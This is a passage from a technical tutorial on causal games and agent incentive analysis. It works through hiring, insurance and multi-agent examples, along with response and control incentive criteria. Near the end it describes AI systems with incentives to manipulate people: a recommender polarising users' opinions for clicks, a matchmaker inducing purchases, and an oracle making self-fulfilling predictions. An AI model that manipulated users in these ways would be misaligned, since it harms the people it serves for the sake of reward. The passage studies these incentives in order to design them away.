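To fix the first problem, they required that the decision-maker's choices cannot change a variable whose parents stay fixed. A diagram that meets this requirement can still contain unnecessary arrows like the one from smoking. The requirement also makes causation relative to the decisions available. In the hiring problem, the only decision is whom to hire, which affects neither diligence nor the record, so both T → S and S → T meet the requirement. To distinguish them, the modeller has to add what Heckerman and Shachter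 call a set decision, an early form of the do-operator whose options are to set the record to good, set it to bad, or do nothing.

Everitt and colleagues require every arrow in a causal influence diagram to be causal, and note that earlier work often applied this requirement only to variables downstream of a decision. The stricter rule suits incentive analysis better because a designer may want to change parts of the environment that the agent cannot affect.

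The statistician Philip Dawid took a similar approach in 2002, adding nodes to influence diagrams to show which kind of intervention is in force. As *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) explains, such a node, called a regime indicator, has an idle setting for when nobody has intervened. In the hiring problem, an indicator F with an arrow into S could be idle, force a good record or force a bad one. The two diagrams then differ in an ordinary conditional independence. If S → T, diligence is independent of F given S, because 80% of those with good records are diligent whether or not someone forced them to take the course. If T → S, the share falls from 80% to 50% when F forces a good record.

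Hammond and colleagues point out that this earlier work on causal influence diagrams did not focus on strategic interaction between several agents. Causal games add that interaction.

### Counterfactuals and structural causal games

Suppose that S → T, and that an applicant who did not take the course turned out to be lazy. A causal game does not contain enough information to determine whether the course would have made this person diligent. It specifies that 80% of people are diligent with the course and 20% without it, but not how a person's outcome with the course relates to the same person's outcome without it.

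There are four possible types of people, and the table gives two mixtures of them that both fit the percentages.

| Type of person | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent only with the course | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Diligent only without the course | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always diligent | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always lazy | 0 | 0.2 |

A structural causal game includes this missing information. Each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and its own noise variable, here the person's type. Hammond and colleagues' version also assumes that the noise variables are independent of one another. Once the agents have policies, the game becomes what Pearl calls a structural causal model, and the modeller can answer counterfactual questions in three steps.

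1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the noise variables in light of what happened. A person who was lazy without the course must be of the first type in mixture A. In mixture B, they are of the first type with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and otherwise always lazy.
2. Action: apply the intervention, here do(S = good), and keep the updated probabilities.
3. Prediction: compute the result in the modified model. The person would have been diligent for certain in mixture A and with probability 0.75 in mixture B.

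No experiment with the course can distinguish the two mixtures, because nobody can both take it and not take it. The observed percentages only narrow the answer to between 0.75 and 1. A structural causal game gives an exact figure, but its accuracy depends on the modeller's assumption about the types.

Heckerman and Shachter described a single-agent version of this construction, Howard Canonical Form, which they named after Ronald Howard. In it, each variable that decisions can affect is a deterministic function of its parents and a mechanism, whose possible values are all the ways the variable could respond. They warn that the number of responses grows quickly. A variable with r values whose relevant parents have q combinations of values has r^q possible responses, so a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents has 2⁸ = 256. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler causal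 game to anyone who doesn't need counterfactuals or the structural version's other features.

### Randomised decision rules

Agents that randomise create a further difficulty. Suppose the hiring system offers jobs to 90% of graduates and 80% of non-graduates, and has just rejected a non-graduate. These rates alone don't determine whether it would have hired this person if they had a degree.

The answer depends on how the system randomises. It might draw one number between 0 and 1 for each applicant, then hire graduates if the number is below 0.9 and non-graduates if it is below 0.8. The rejected applicant's number must have been above 0.8, so there is a 50% chance that a degree would have got them the job. But if the system instead hires non-graduates when the number is above 0.2, the rejected applicant's number was below 0.2, and a degree would certainly have got them the job. If the system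 makes separate, independent draws for graduates and non-graduates, the answer is 90%.

All three systems follow the same decision rule, so they have the same expected utility and are in equilibrium with the same policies. Hammond and colleagues note that infinitely many deterministic mechanisms typically produce a given decision rule. When nothing is known about the mechanism, they propose treating the agent's randomisation as independent across observations and across decision rules, which gives 90% here. This is a convention, so a designer who can inspect the system's code should use the actual mechanism.

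The other difficulty in games is that a counterfactual change might have led the agents to a different equilibrium. This difficulty does not arise while the policies stay fixed.

### Interventions in game trees

A modeller can ask causal questions of a game tree. Hammond and colleagues show how to intervene on a tree by replacing the probabilities at the relevant nodes. In a tree that starts with diligence and continues with the record, the modeller sets the record to good at both nodes that determine it. The firm then earns 0.5, as in the causal game with T → S.

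But the tree needs the same kind of causal assumption as the MAID. A game theorist could equally put the record before diligence, since the system sees only the record and its best policy is the same. Intervening on that tree gives 2.0. The modeller therefore has to require that the order of moves reflects causation, which an ordinary game tree does not require. They must also specify which nodes represent the same variable. Hammond and colleagues do this with intervention sets, which group nodes much as information sets do, but so that they can be changed together.

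Even then, the fixed order limits which interventions the modeller can describe. Suppose the tree also includes whether the applicant lives nearby, placed after the record, and the firm considers offering the course only to people who live nearby. The tree cannot represent this, because an intervention at a node can depend only on what came earlier on the path. In the causal game, the modeller replaces the arrows into the record with one from location. Redrawing the tree with location first would solve this problem, but the tree could not then represent an intervention that makes location depend on the record, such as moving everyone who completes the course closer to the firm.

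Counterfactuals can also be computed, but the answer can depend on how the modeller draws the tree. An existing procedure for probability trees updates the probabilities before the observed event, applies the intervention, and restores the original probabilities after it. In a tree with the record first and diligence second, this gives a 0.8 chance that the course would have worked for the lazy applicant who skipped it. The procedure in effect redraws the person's response to the course and ignores the evidence their laziness gives about their type. If the tree instead begins with a chance move that picks the type from mixture B, the answer is 0.75, as in the structural causal game.

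Trees have an advantage when different paths involve different events. If only hired applicants receive a performance review, a tree can leave the review out of the paths that end in rejection, whereas a causal game needs a review variable with a dummy value for rejected applicants. Hammond and colleagues also consider trees more natural when A depends on B in some circumstances and B on A in others. But when a path leaves out a variable, some questions about that variable have no well-defined answer in the tree.

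## Interventions on policies, before and after agents adapt

The interventions so far left the agents' policies unchanged. If the training course taught nothing, a lottery for places reduced the firm's average payoff to 0, because the system kept relying on records that had become uninformative. A system that adapted its policy to the lottery would hire everyone, and the firm would earn 0.5. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on whether the agents learn of it in time to choose new policies.

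Standard causal models don't represent how agents adapt to an intervention. They assume that the mechanisms behind the variables are independent, so the do-operator can change one without changing the rest. This assumption is reasonable for a mechanism such as the effect of a course on diligence. A hiring policy is also a mechanism, since it turns an applicant's education into an offer or a rejection, but a rational agent chooses it in light of all the other mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues point out that games therefore violate the assumption, and they add the missing dependencies between mechanisms to the graph.

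### Building the mechanised graph

For the job market, the modeller starts with the five-node MAID and extends it in three steps.

1. Give each node a new parent, its mechanism variable. For temperament, this is the share of people who are hard-working. For each utility it is the payoff function, and for each decision it is the decision rule.
2. Draw arrows into the two decision-rule nodes from the mechanisms that the agent might take into account. With four other mechanisms for each rule, there are at most eight such arrows.
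3. Specify a rationality relation for each decision. For every combination of values of the other mechanisms, it lists the decision rules that the agent might choose.

The third step uses a relation rather than a function because an agent may be indifferent between several rules. The usual choice is the best-response relation, which lists every rule that maximises the agent's expected utility given everything else. Hammond and colleagues call a set of policies that satisfies all the relations a rational outcome. If every agent has a single decision and plays best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. If real AI agents turn out to settle for any rule close enough to the best one, or to always randomise, a modeller can write down relations that describe that behaviour.

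The original graph has no cycles, but the arrows among mechanisms can create cycles. A cycle may have several solutions or none, so the answer to a causal question about a game is in general a set of values.

### Strategic relevance

Some of the eight arrows turn out to be unnecessary. Koller and Milch introduced strategic relevance to find out which other decision rules an agent needs to know. The rule for a decision E is relevant to the rule for a decision D if a change in E's rule can make an optimal rule for D suboptimal. To test for this, add a node M with an arrow into E, to represent E's decision rule. With Pa_D (the observations at D) and U_D (the agent's utilities downstream of D) as before, E's rule is irrelevant to D's if and only if

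M ⊥ U_D | Pa_D ∪ {D}

Let D be the hiring decision and E the education decision, and let M stand for the rule behind whichever decision it points to. On the path M → education ← temperament → firm's utility, education is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path. The worker's rule is therefore relevant to the system's, because what the system can infer about temperament from a degree depends on who gets one. The system's rule is also relevant to the worker's, because the path M → hiring → worker's utility is open. Each side needs to know the other's rule, so the arrows between the two rules form a cycle.

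Hammond and colleagues extend the test to the mechanisms of chance and utility variables. For best responses, they also count a mechanism as relevant if it can affect what the agent observes, because a best response only has to be optimal in situations that actually occur. If everyone is hard-working, a best response can include any rule for lazy people, so the share of hard-working people is relevant to the worker's rule. That share stops being relevant if we require the worker to choose well for both temperaments, even if one never occurs, since workers know their own temperament.

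The test removes two of the eight arrows, the one from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule and the one from the worker's payoffs to the system's rule. The firm's payoffs matter to the worker only because they help predict whom the system will hire, so they add nothing once the worker knows the hiring rule. The mechanisms and the six remaining arrows make up the relevance graph. As with the test for value of information, a missing arrow rules out direct relevance whatever the numbers, while a remaining arrow means relevance for at least some numbers.

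### Three families of equilibria

Each of the three equilibria described at the start belongs to a family, and together these families cover every equilibrium of the job market when half of all people are hard-working.

- **Nobody attends university.** The system hires all non-graduates. It would hire a graduate with some probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The worker averages 5.
- **Half of the hard-working people attend, and no lazy people do.** The system hires all graduates and 80% of non-graduates. The worker averages 4.
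- **Everyone attends.** The system hires all graduates. It would hire a non-graduate with some probability r of at most 0.6. The worker averages 7/2.

The limit on r comes from lazy workers, who get 3 by attending and 5r by staying away. q has no limit, because a worker who is sure of a job without a degree has no reason to earn one. The firm averages 0.5 in all three families.

In equilibrium, q and r affect nobody's payoff, because they concern applicants who never appear. An intervention can make such applicants appear.

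### Secret and announced changes

A post-policy intervention takes place after the agents have chosen their policies, and none of them adapts. The modeller solves the original game and then changes a variable. In a pre-policy intervention, the agents know of the change before they choose their policies. The modeller changes a mechanism and then looks for the rational outcomes of the resulting game. Hammond and colleagues stress that the two differ in what the agents know when they choose, not in the order of moves in the game.

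Suppose someone forces every worker to attend university without the hiring system's knowledge. Attending costs 3/2 on average and leads to a job worth 5 with probability q, so the worker's expected payoff is 5q − 3/2. In the first family, this can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. In the other two families the system hires all graduates, and the payoff is 7/2. (Hammond and colleagues give only the end points, −3/2 and 7/2, but every value in between is also possible.)

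If the system knows about the order, it expects half of all graduates to be hard-working. This is above the threshold of one third, so it hires them, and the worker gets 7/2 for certain.

Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the lottery is public, a degree is unrelated to temperament, and the system's best policy is to hire everyone. The worker's expected payoff is then 5 − ½ · 3/2 = 17/4. If the lottery is secret, the system keeps its old rule, and the result again depends on the equilibrium.

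| Worker's expected payoff | Nobody attended before | Half of the hard-working did | Everyone did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Secret order to attend | 5q − 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Announced order to attend | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Secret lottery | 1.75 + 2.5q | 3.75 | 1.75 + 2.5r |
| Announced lottery | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The announced lottery guarantees the worker the best result that the secret lottery could give. But it raises the worker's payoff only relative to the second and third families, by 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. Where nobody went to university before, it lowers the worker's payoff by 0.75. So a designer can't tell whether the lottery would help workers without knowing, or assuming, which equilibrium holds now.

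If we instead observe that a worker chose university, we can rule out the first family, and the worker's expected payoff is 4 or 7/2. If we learn that workers always attend, only 7/2 remains. We could never observe workers using the lottery's rule in the original game, because no equilibrium contains it. We can still analyse the lottery as an intervention by replacing the worker's rationality relation with the fixed rule.

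### A ban on price discrimination

Hammond and colleagues apply pre-policy interventions to the UK home insurance market. Insurers there attracted new customers with low prices and charged them more when they renewed. The Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator, proposed to ban the practice. It expected fewer customers to switch insurer, renewing customers to pay less, and customers to be better off on average.

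The model has two insurers and one customer, who already has a policy with one of them. Each insurer's pricing algorithm is told which insurer the customer is with and quotes a price at the same time as its rival. The customer then renews, switches or goes without insurance. Market data from 2013 to 2018 supply most of the numbers: a policy costs the insurer £206 and is worth £296 to the customer, and switching costs the customer £38. 72% of customers are savvy, meaning they are willing to switch, and the other 28% never do. Hammond and colleagues also assume that 60% of customers start with the first insurer and that the agents play an equilibrium without randomisation, in which each agent's strategy is still optimal if the others make small mistakes.

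Without the ban, insurers charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244, the most they can charge before savvy customers leave. A customer's expected utility is 296 − 244 = 52. The ban removes the arrows from the customer's current insurer to the two prices. Because insurers know about the ban before they deploy their algorithms, it is a pre-policy intervention.

| Hammond and colleagues' results | Price for new customers | Price for renewing customers | Customer's expected utility |
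|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | £206 | £244 | 52 |
| Ban | £288 or £250, depending on the insurer | £288 or £250 | 23.12 |
| Ban, and switching is free | £224 | £224 | 72 |

In these results, the ban reduces switching, as the regulator expected, but renewing customers pay more and customers as a whole are worse off. Hammond and colleagues explain that insurers would rather charge high prices to customers who will not leave than compete for those who might. Removing switching costs as well produces the benefits the regulator wanted.

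The figures for the ban are unreliable, however. The printed prices give an expected utility of 0.6 · 8 + 0.4 · 46 = 23.2, slightly different from the reported value. More seriously, the prices are not an equilibrium of the model as described. They differ by exactly £38, so the first insurer's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and switching. If they switch, the first insurer would earn more by charging £287 and keeping them. If they stay, the second would earn more by charging £249 and winning them over. The price of £224 is not an equilibrium either, because either insurer could charge £223 and attract all the savvy customers. The study shows how to express a regulator's proposal as an intervention, but is not good evidence about what the ban would do.

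### Is a pre-policy intervention just a new game?

A game theorist might object that predicting the effect of an announced change does not require a causal graph, because one can write down the changed game and solve it. Hammond and colleagues largely accept this. They say that the agents knowingly play a slightly different game, and that in the insurance model the analysis essentially reduces to solving it. The objection does not apply to secret changes, because the agents then follow rules that may no longer be optimal.

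The same is true of the job market, where the two decision rules depend on each other. Suppose university fees rise by 3.5, so that attending costs a hard-working person 4.5 and a lazy person 5.5. Perfect sorting, in which only hard-working people attend, then becomes an equilibrium. If the system hires only graduates, hard-working people get 0.5 by attending and 0 otherwise, while lazy people would get −0.5 by attending. Although the fees enter only the worker's payoffs, both rules can change, so the modeller has to solve the whole game again.

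The relevance graph saves work when the rules do not all depend on one another. In a variant by Hammond and colleagues, the firm cares about education and not about temperament. Say that it earns 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring a non-graduate and 0 for rejecting anyone. The path from the worker's rule through temperament no longer reaches the firm's utility, so the system can find its best rule, which is to hire only graduates, without knowing who attends. If fees rise by 3.5, the modeller keeps this rule and recalculates only the worker's. Hard-working people still attend and lazy people stop. (This assumes that the system chooses the best option for every level of education, including any that never occurs.)

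In a larger game, the modeller can group the decision rules that depend on one another in cycles and solve the groups one at a time. After an intervention, only the groups downstream of the change need solving again. Hammond and colleagues note that game trees generally do not allow this, because they do not represent the dependencies between decision rules. Even before knowing any payoffs, the modeller can use the graph to see which agents might react to a change.

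Solving groups separately also eliminates some implausible equilibria. The variant has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody attends and the system rejects everyone. The threat to reject graduates is not credible, since hiring one would earn the firm 3, but the system never has to carry it out because nobody attends. Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring an equilibrium in every subgame, a part of the tree that can be treated as a separate game. This tree has no subgame smaller than the whole, because the information sets connect the branches for hard-working and lazy people. In the MAID, the hiring decision forms its own subgame once education is known, so the requirement excludes this equilibrium.

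The graph also helps with counterfactual questions in which agents would have adapted. Suppose we change the variant so that the firm earns 0 whether it hires or rejects a non-graduate, and we know that the system in fact hires everyone. Nobody attends university, and workers earn 5. Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to work out what workers would have earned if the university had closed and everyone had known.

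The simpler way is to discard what we know about the policies and solve the changed game from scratch. The system might then hire non-graduates with any probability, so workers could earn anything from 0 to 5. We can instead keep every decision rule that the intervention cannot affect. The closure changes only the worker's rule, and the system's rule doesn't depend on it, so the system still hires everyone and workers still earn 5. This answer is more sensible but requires a more complicated procedure, and Hammond and colleagues use the simpler approach in most of their paper.

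### Changes that only some agents know about

In practice, often only some agents know about a change. A worker may have another job offer that the firm does not know about, while the firm has hiring quotas it has not disclosed. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to cases where each agent knows about a different subset of the changes.

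Mishra and colleagues prove that a modeller can build any intervention from four operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. The general proof simply adds every variable of the new game and deletes every variable of the old one, so the result is less informative than it may sound. Their second theorem is more useful. It arranges the operations in a sequence such that each agent's view of the game appears at some stage, with later operations undoing earlier ones where necessary. At each stage, an algorithm finds an equilibrium, fixes the policies of the agents who will learn nothing more, and applies the next changes. They acknowledge that this is computationally intractable in general.

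The prisoner's dilemma shows how a partly visible reward can backfire. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Defecting is always better for each prisoner, so they serve four years in total. Suppose someone promises Alice that both will go free if both cooperate, but withdraws the offer before Bob chooses. Alice sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she cooperates or defects with equal probability while Bob defects, the expected total is ½ · 5 + ½ · 4 = 4.5 years instead of 4.

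A designer may also want to stop one agent's policy from depending on another's. Mishra and colleagues measure how robust such a dependence is by the smallest number of variables one has to intervene on to remove it. In the job market, one is enough. Either forcing everyone to attend university or hiding education from the system makes the worker's policy irrelevant to the system. With the numbers used here, if education is hidden, the system hires everyone, nobody pays for university, and the worker gets 5, the most they get in any of the original equilibria. The firm still earns 0.5.

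### Commitment

An agent can sometimes gain by announcing its policy and sticking to it. In a causal game, this is an intervention that fixes the decision rule of one agent (the leader) and is known to the other (the follower). Mishra and colleagues illustrate it with the following game, in which the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
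|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Top, which is better whatever the follower does. The follower responds with Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between the rows, Right gives the follower 1 on average and Left only 0.5, so the follower plays Right and the leader averages ½ · 4 + ½ · 3 = 3.5. The best commitment is to play Top with probability 2/3. The follower is then indifferent, and if it chooses Right, the leader averages 11/3, or about 3.67.

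The follower has to know about the commitment. If the leader commits to Bottom in secret, the follower still plays Left and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2, which is the payoff without any commitment.)

The hiring firm could benefit in the same way. Suppose it publicly commits its system to hire all graduates and 61% of non-graduates. Anyone who doesn't attend then gets 3.05 on average. Attending gives hard-working people 4 and lazy people 3, so only hard-working people attend. The firm earns ½ · 3 − ½ · 0.61 · 2 = 0.89 on average, compared with 0.5 in every equilibrium of the original game. But every non-graduate is now lazy, so the firm would rather reject them all. The commitment works only if workers believe that the firm will not change the rule later.

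### Guiding one agent in a team

Multi-agent reinforcement learning uses rewards to train several agents by trial and error. Agents that learn separately often have trouble coordinating, because each one's best policy keeps shifting as the others learn. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to cycles in the relevance graph and propose breaking them by guiding a single agent, which takes less work than guiding the whole team.

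In their small example, two logistics companies share a warehouse. Each can organise its space well or work as fast as possible. Each earns 9 if both organise and 5 if both rush. If only one organises, it earns 3 and the other earns 6. The game has two equilibria, one where both organise and one where both rush. If an outside adviser gets one company to organise, the other does best to organise too, and they reach the better equilibrium.

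In the full method, a small neural network gives the chosen agent an extra input, and the agent earns an extra reward for pursuing an additional goal. Liu and colleagues tested this in two environments, with five random seeds per result and 95% confidence intervals. In the first, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and the chosen agent had an additional goal such as reaching a particular landmark. The second was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give a limited number of hints. The additional goal in Hanabi was to follow a convention that human players use, such as warning a partner who holds a valuable card.

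In the landmark task, guided agents that learned separately did about as well as agents trained together by a standard method. In two-player Hanabi, they did as well or better. Guided agents also outperformed unguided ones in a four-player version. Guiding every agent gave similar task scores to guiding one, but the agents followed the convention less closely. Giving one agent the extra reward without the extra network achieved the additional goal but worsened performance on the main task. When noisy observations appeared only in testing, the guided agents lost their advantage over the stronger baseline.

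These results support the training method more than the explanation based on cycles. The guided agent's reward still includes the team's score, which depends on what every agent does. By the d-separation test, the other agents' rules are therefore still relevant to its own, and the cycle remains unless something else holds the guided agent's policy fixed. Liu and colleagues also chose the guided agent by hand and assumed that the designer knows the structure of the game. In a variant of the landmark task where one agent moved five times as fast as the others, guiding a slower agent helped the team slightly more than guiding the fast one.

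## Response and control incentives and their graphical criteria

Value of information concerns what an agent would gain by observing a variable. *Agent Incentives* adds three concepts for what an agent reacts to and what it has reason to influence: response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives. Each has a graphical test, and all three assume a single decision. In the job market, we can apply them to the hiring system by fixing the worker's policy.

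### Response incentives

Let D(ε) be the decision when the noise variables of a structural causal game take the values ε, and D_x(ε) the decision that would have resulted if someone had set X to x. A policy responds to X if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe the change in X as a post-policy intervention, meaning that it may change the decision but not the policy.

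Suppose only hard-working people attend university. The system's only optimal policy is to hire graduates and reject everyone else. If a hard-working applicant had been lazy, they would have skipped university and been rejected. So there is a response incentive on temperament, even though the system never observes it.

Now suppose half of the hard-working people attend and none of the lazy ones do. Hiring everyone is then an optimal policy that responds to neither temperament nor education, so there is no response incentive on either. But hiring only graduates is just as good for the firm, and that policy responds to both. So a system without a response incentive has nothing to gain by responding, but it may still respond.

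A graph admits a response incentive on a variable X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision D. The minimal reduction is the graph without the arrows into D from observations that the agent can ignore.

The criterion is sound because the agent always has an optimal policy that uses only the remaining observations. If no directed path leads from X to D in the reduced graph, a change in X cannot affect any of those observations, so that policy doesn't respond to X. One such policy is enough to rule out the incentive.

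To prove completeness, *Agent Incentives* constructs a game with the incentive on any graph that has such a path. In the simplest case, a fair coin flip sets S to +1 or −1, and the agent earns S · D. The agent observes W = X · S, where X is normally 1, so its best policy is D = W, which earns 1 every time. If someone sets X to 0, the agent observes 0 whichever way the coin lands, so it must make the same decision for both sides. This changes its decision for at least one side, which means every optimal policy responds to X.

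For this criterion and those below, completeness again means only that if a graph meets the criterion, some game on that graph has the incentive. The game with the half-attending workers, for example, does not have it.

### Response incentives and fairness

A response incentive can be desirable, for example on a shutdown button. It can also be a warning sign, for example when a system decides about people and X is their race or gender. Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is counterfactually fair if changing a sensitive attribute would not have changed it. Formally, a policy is fair with respect to an attribute A if

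P(D_a′ = d | pa_D, a) = P(D = d | pa_D, a)

for every decision d, every set of observations pa_D and every pair of values a and a′. The left side is the probability of decision d for a person with attribute a and observations pa_D, had their attribute been a′ instead.

*Agent Incentives* proves that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to A if and only if there is a response incentive on A. If some optimal policy doesn't respond to A, it is fair by definition. For the other direction, if an optimal policy is fair but randomises, we can put the possible decisions in a fixed order and define a new policy that, for each set of observations, always takes the first decision the original policy sometimes makes. The new policy is still optimal. Because the original policy is fair, changing A doesn't change which decisions it might make, so the new policy doesn't respond to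 A.

Suppose the university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school has applicants from two racial groups of equal size, A and B, and two schools, North and South. In group A, 80% attend North, compared with 20% in group B. At North, 90% of students go on to get high grades, compared with 30% at South. The predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction of "high" or "low" and 0 otherwise.

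It does best by predicting high grades for North and low grades for South, which is right ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.7 = 80% of the time. At least 80 − 20 = 60% of applicants would have attended the other school and received the other prediction if their race had been different. The exact share depends on the noise variables.

Without high school as an input, the predictor does best to predict high grades for everyone and is right 60% of the time.

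| Predictor's inputs | Accuracy | Value of also seeing race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| Gender only | 0.60 | 0.08 | No |

Kusner and colleagues showed that a decision can be unfair with respect to an attribute only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. Gender meets this condition in both designs because it is an input to the predictor. But using gender does not improve the predictor's performance, so there is no response incentive on it. The response incentive criterion therefore distinguishes unfairness that training would reward from unfairness that is only possible.

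One can dispute whether the first design is unfair to group B. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) mentions the objection that counterfactual fairness is too strict, because an attribute may affect a decision through something that the decision-maker may reasonably consider. In a well-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men at a higher rate than women, but women had applied to more competitive departments.

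Everitt and colleagues compare two universities that both use applicants' department choice in admissions. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other wants to skew admissions by gender and uses department choice as a proxy. Both graphs have the same path from gender through department choice to admission, so both admit a response incentive on gender, but only the second university would gain from knowing an applicant's gender.

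Carey and colleagues therefore suggest treating an incentive as unfair only if the attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. By this rule, neither design of the grade predictor has an unfair incentive on race, because each meets only one of the conditions. The two standards give different results for the first design, and we cannot tell from the graph whether high school is a legitimate reason for a prediction.

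### Value of control

X has value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing how X comes about:

value of control = (highest expected utility over policies and mechanisms for X) − (highest expected utility over policies alone)

The new mechanism is a soft intervention, so X may still depend on its parents in the graph. Suppose nobody attends university and the firm earns 0.5 on average. If the system could make everyone hard-working, the firm would earn 3, so control of temperament is worth 2.5. If it could decide who attends university, it would send only the hard-working and the firm would earn 1.5, so control of education is worth 1.

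Temperament affects the firm's payoff directly, whereas education matters only because the system can use it to decide whom to hire. Everitt and colleagues call the first gain an incentive for direct control and the second an incentive for information.

A graph admits value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to one of the agent's utility variables. The path may pass through the decision. If the hiring system already observes temperament through a personality test, the reduction deletes the arrow from education to hiring, and controlling education no longer has value.

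The soundness proof again uses an optimal policy that depends only on the remaining observations. If no path leads from X to a utility in the reduced graph, that policy's expected utility is the same whatever the mechanism for X. The completeness proof constructs a game for each kind of path. If the path avoids the decision, X is normally 0 and every later variable on the path copies it, so setting X to 1 raises the utility from 0 to 1. If the path passes through the decision, the proof uses the game with the hidden coin, but with X normally 0. The agent's expected utility is then 0, and controlling X lets it see the coin and get a utility of 1.

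### Instrumental control incentives

The hiring system cannot change anyone's temperament, however valuable that would be. An instrumental control incentive therefore also requires that the agent's decision affects X. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, U_{X_d}, which is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects.

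There is an instrumental control incentive on X, for given observations pa_D, if for every optimal policy some alternative decision d satisfies

E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D]

Everitt and colleagues explain the control incentive in their post by imagining that the agent makes two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. The incentive is present if the first copy affects the agent's utility.

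In one example, a recommender can show a neutral or a polarising post. The user's opinion is moderate after a neutral post and strong after a polarising one. The recommender earns 1 per click, and the average number of clicks depends on both the post and the opinion.

| | Moderate opinion | Strong opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 5 clicks | 7 clicks |
| Polarising post | 4 clicks | 8 clicks |

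A neutral post gets 5 clicks and a polarising post gets 8, so the system shows the polarising one. If the user had seen that post but kept the moderate opinion they would have had after the neutral one, the system would have got only 4 clicks. Because 4 differs from 8, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. 4 is also fewer than the neutral post's 5, so the system chooses the polarising post only because it changes the user's opinion.

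A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to one of the agent's utility variables. Without a path from D to X, the decision cannot change X, and without a path from X to a utility variable, changing X cannot affect the agent's utility. In both cases, U_{X_d} = U. To show that the criterion is complete, let D be 0 or 1 and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. The best decision is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1, but the utility would be 0 if X took the value it has under D = 0.

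### Changing the recommender's objective

The designer can remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. No path then leads from the changed opinion to the reward. If the user starts out moderate, the model predicts 5 clicks for the neutral post and 4 for the polarising one, so the system shows the neutral post and gets 3 fewer clicks per user than before.

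The redesign works only if the model predicts how the original user would react. If its training data come from users whose opinions had already shifted, it may predict 8 clicks for the polarising post. The system will then show that post and change the user's opinion as a side effect, even though it has no instrumental control incentive on the opinion. To avoid this, *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it by itself. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that having no incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it.

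The same could happen in an example from *Counterfactual control incentives*, in which a mobile game matches a new player with a more skilled opponent who has an expensive item. The new player loses, decides that the item is the key to winning and buys it. The matchmaking system's reward rises with player spending, so it has a control incentive on how the player ranks the items. If the designer instead rewards the spending predicted from the player's original ranking, the control incentive disappears. But the system will keep arranging such matches if the model still predicts that they lead to the highest spending.

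### How the definitions changed

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues used only two incentive concepts, the observation incentive and the intervention incentive. An agent had an observation incentive on X if X had value of information, and an intervention incentive on X if X had value of control. They noted that an intervention incentive may concern something the agent cannot affect, such as the strength of gravity. They still considered such incentives worth knowing about, because a model may leave out ways the agent can influence its environment. In *Super Mario*, for example, players have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code.

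A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that these definitions overstate the incentives that shape behaviour. Under them, a chess program that cannot make the other player resign still has an intervention incentive on that player giving up at once. A pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Carey and colleagues added control incentives, which apply only to what the agent's decision can affect, and response incentives, which apply only to what can affect its decision. Both definitions use counterfactuals, so the framework changed from ordinary causal influence diagrams to structural ones.

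Everitt and colleagues' example of a question-answering system shows what the new definitions add. Someone asks the system whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, and the system earns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If it answers "no", the company goes bankrupt with probability 0.1, so the system averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it answers "yes", investors panic and the probability rises to 0.95, so the system averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. It therefore does best by making a self-fulfilling prediction.

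In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. After asking the question, the user tosses a coin. On heads, people read the answer and the system earns 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system earns its reward for accuracy. If the system doesn't know the result of the toss, it does best to answer "no", because its answer cannot affect the company when its reward depends on accuracy.

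By the 2019 definition, there is still an intervention incentive on the company's fate after tails, because the system would gain if it could make the outcome certain. There is no instrumental control incentive after either result, because the company's fate doesn't affect the reward after heads, and the answer doesn't affect the company after tails.

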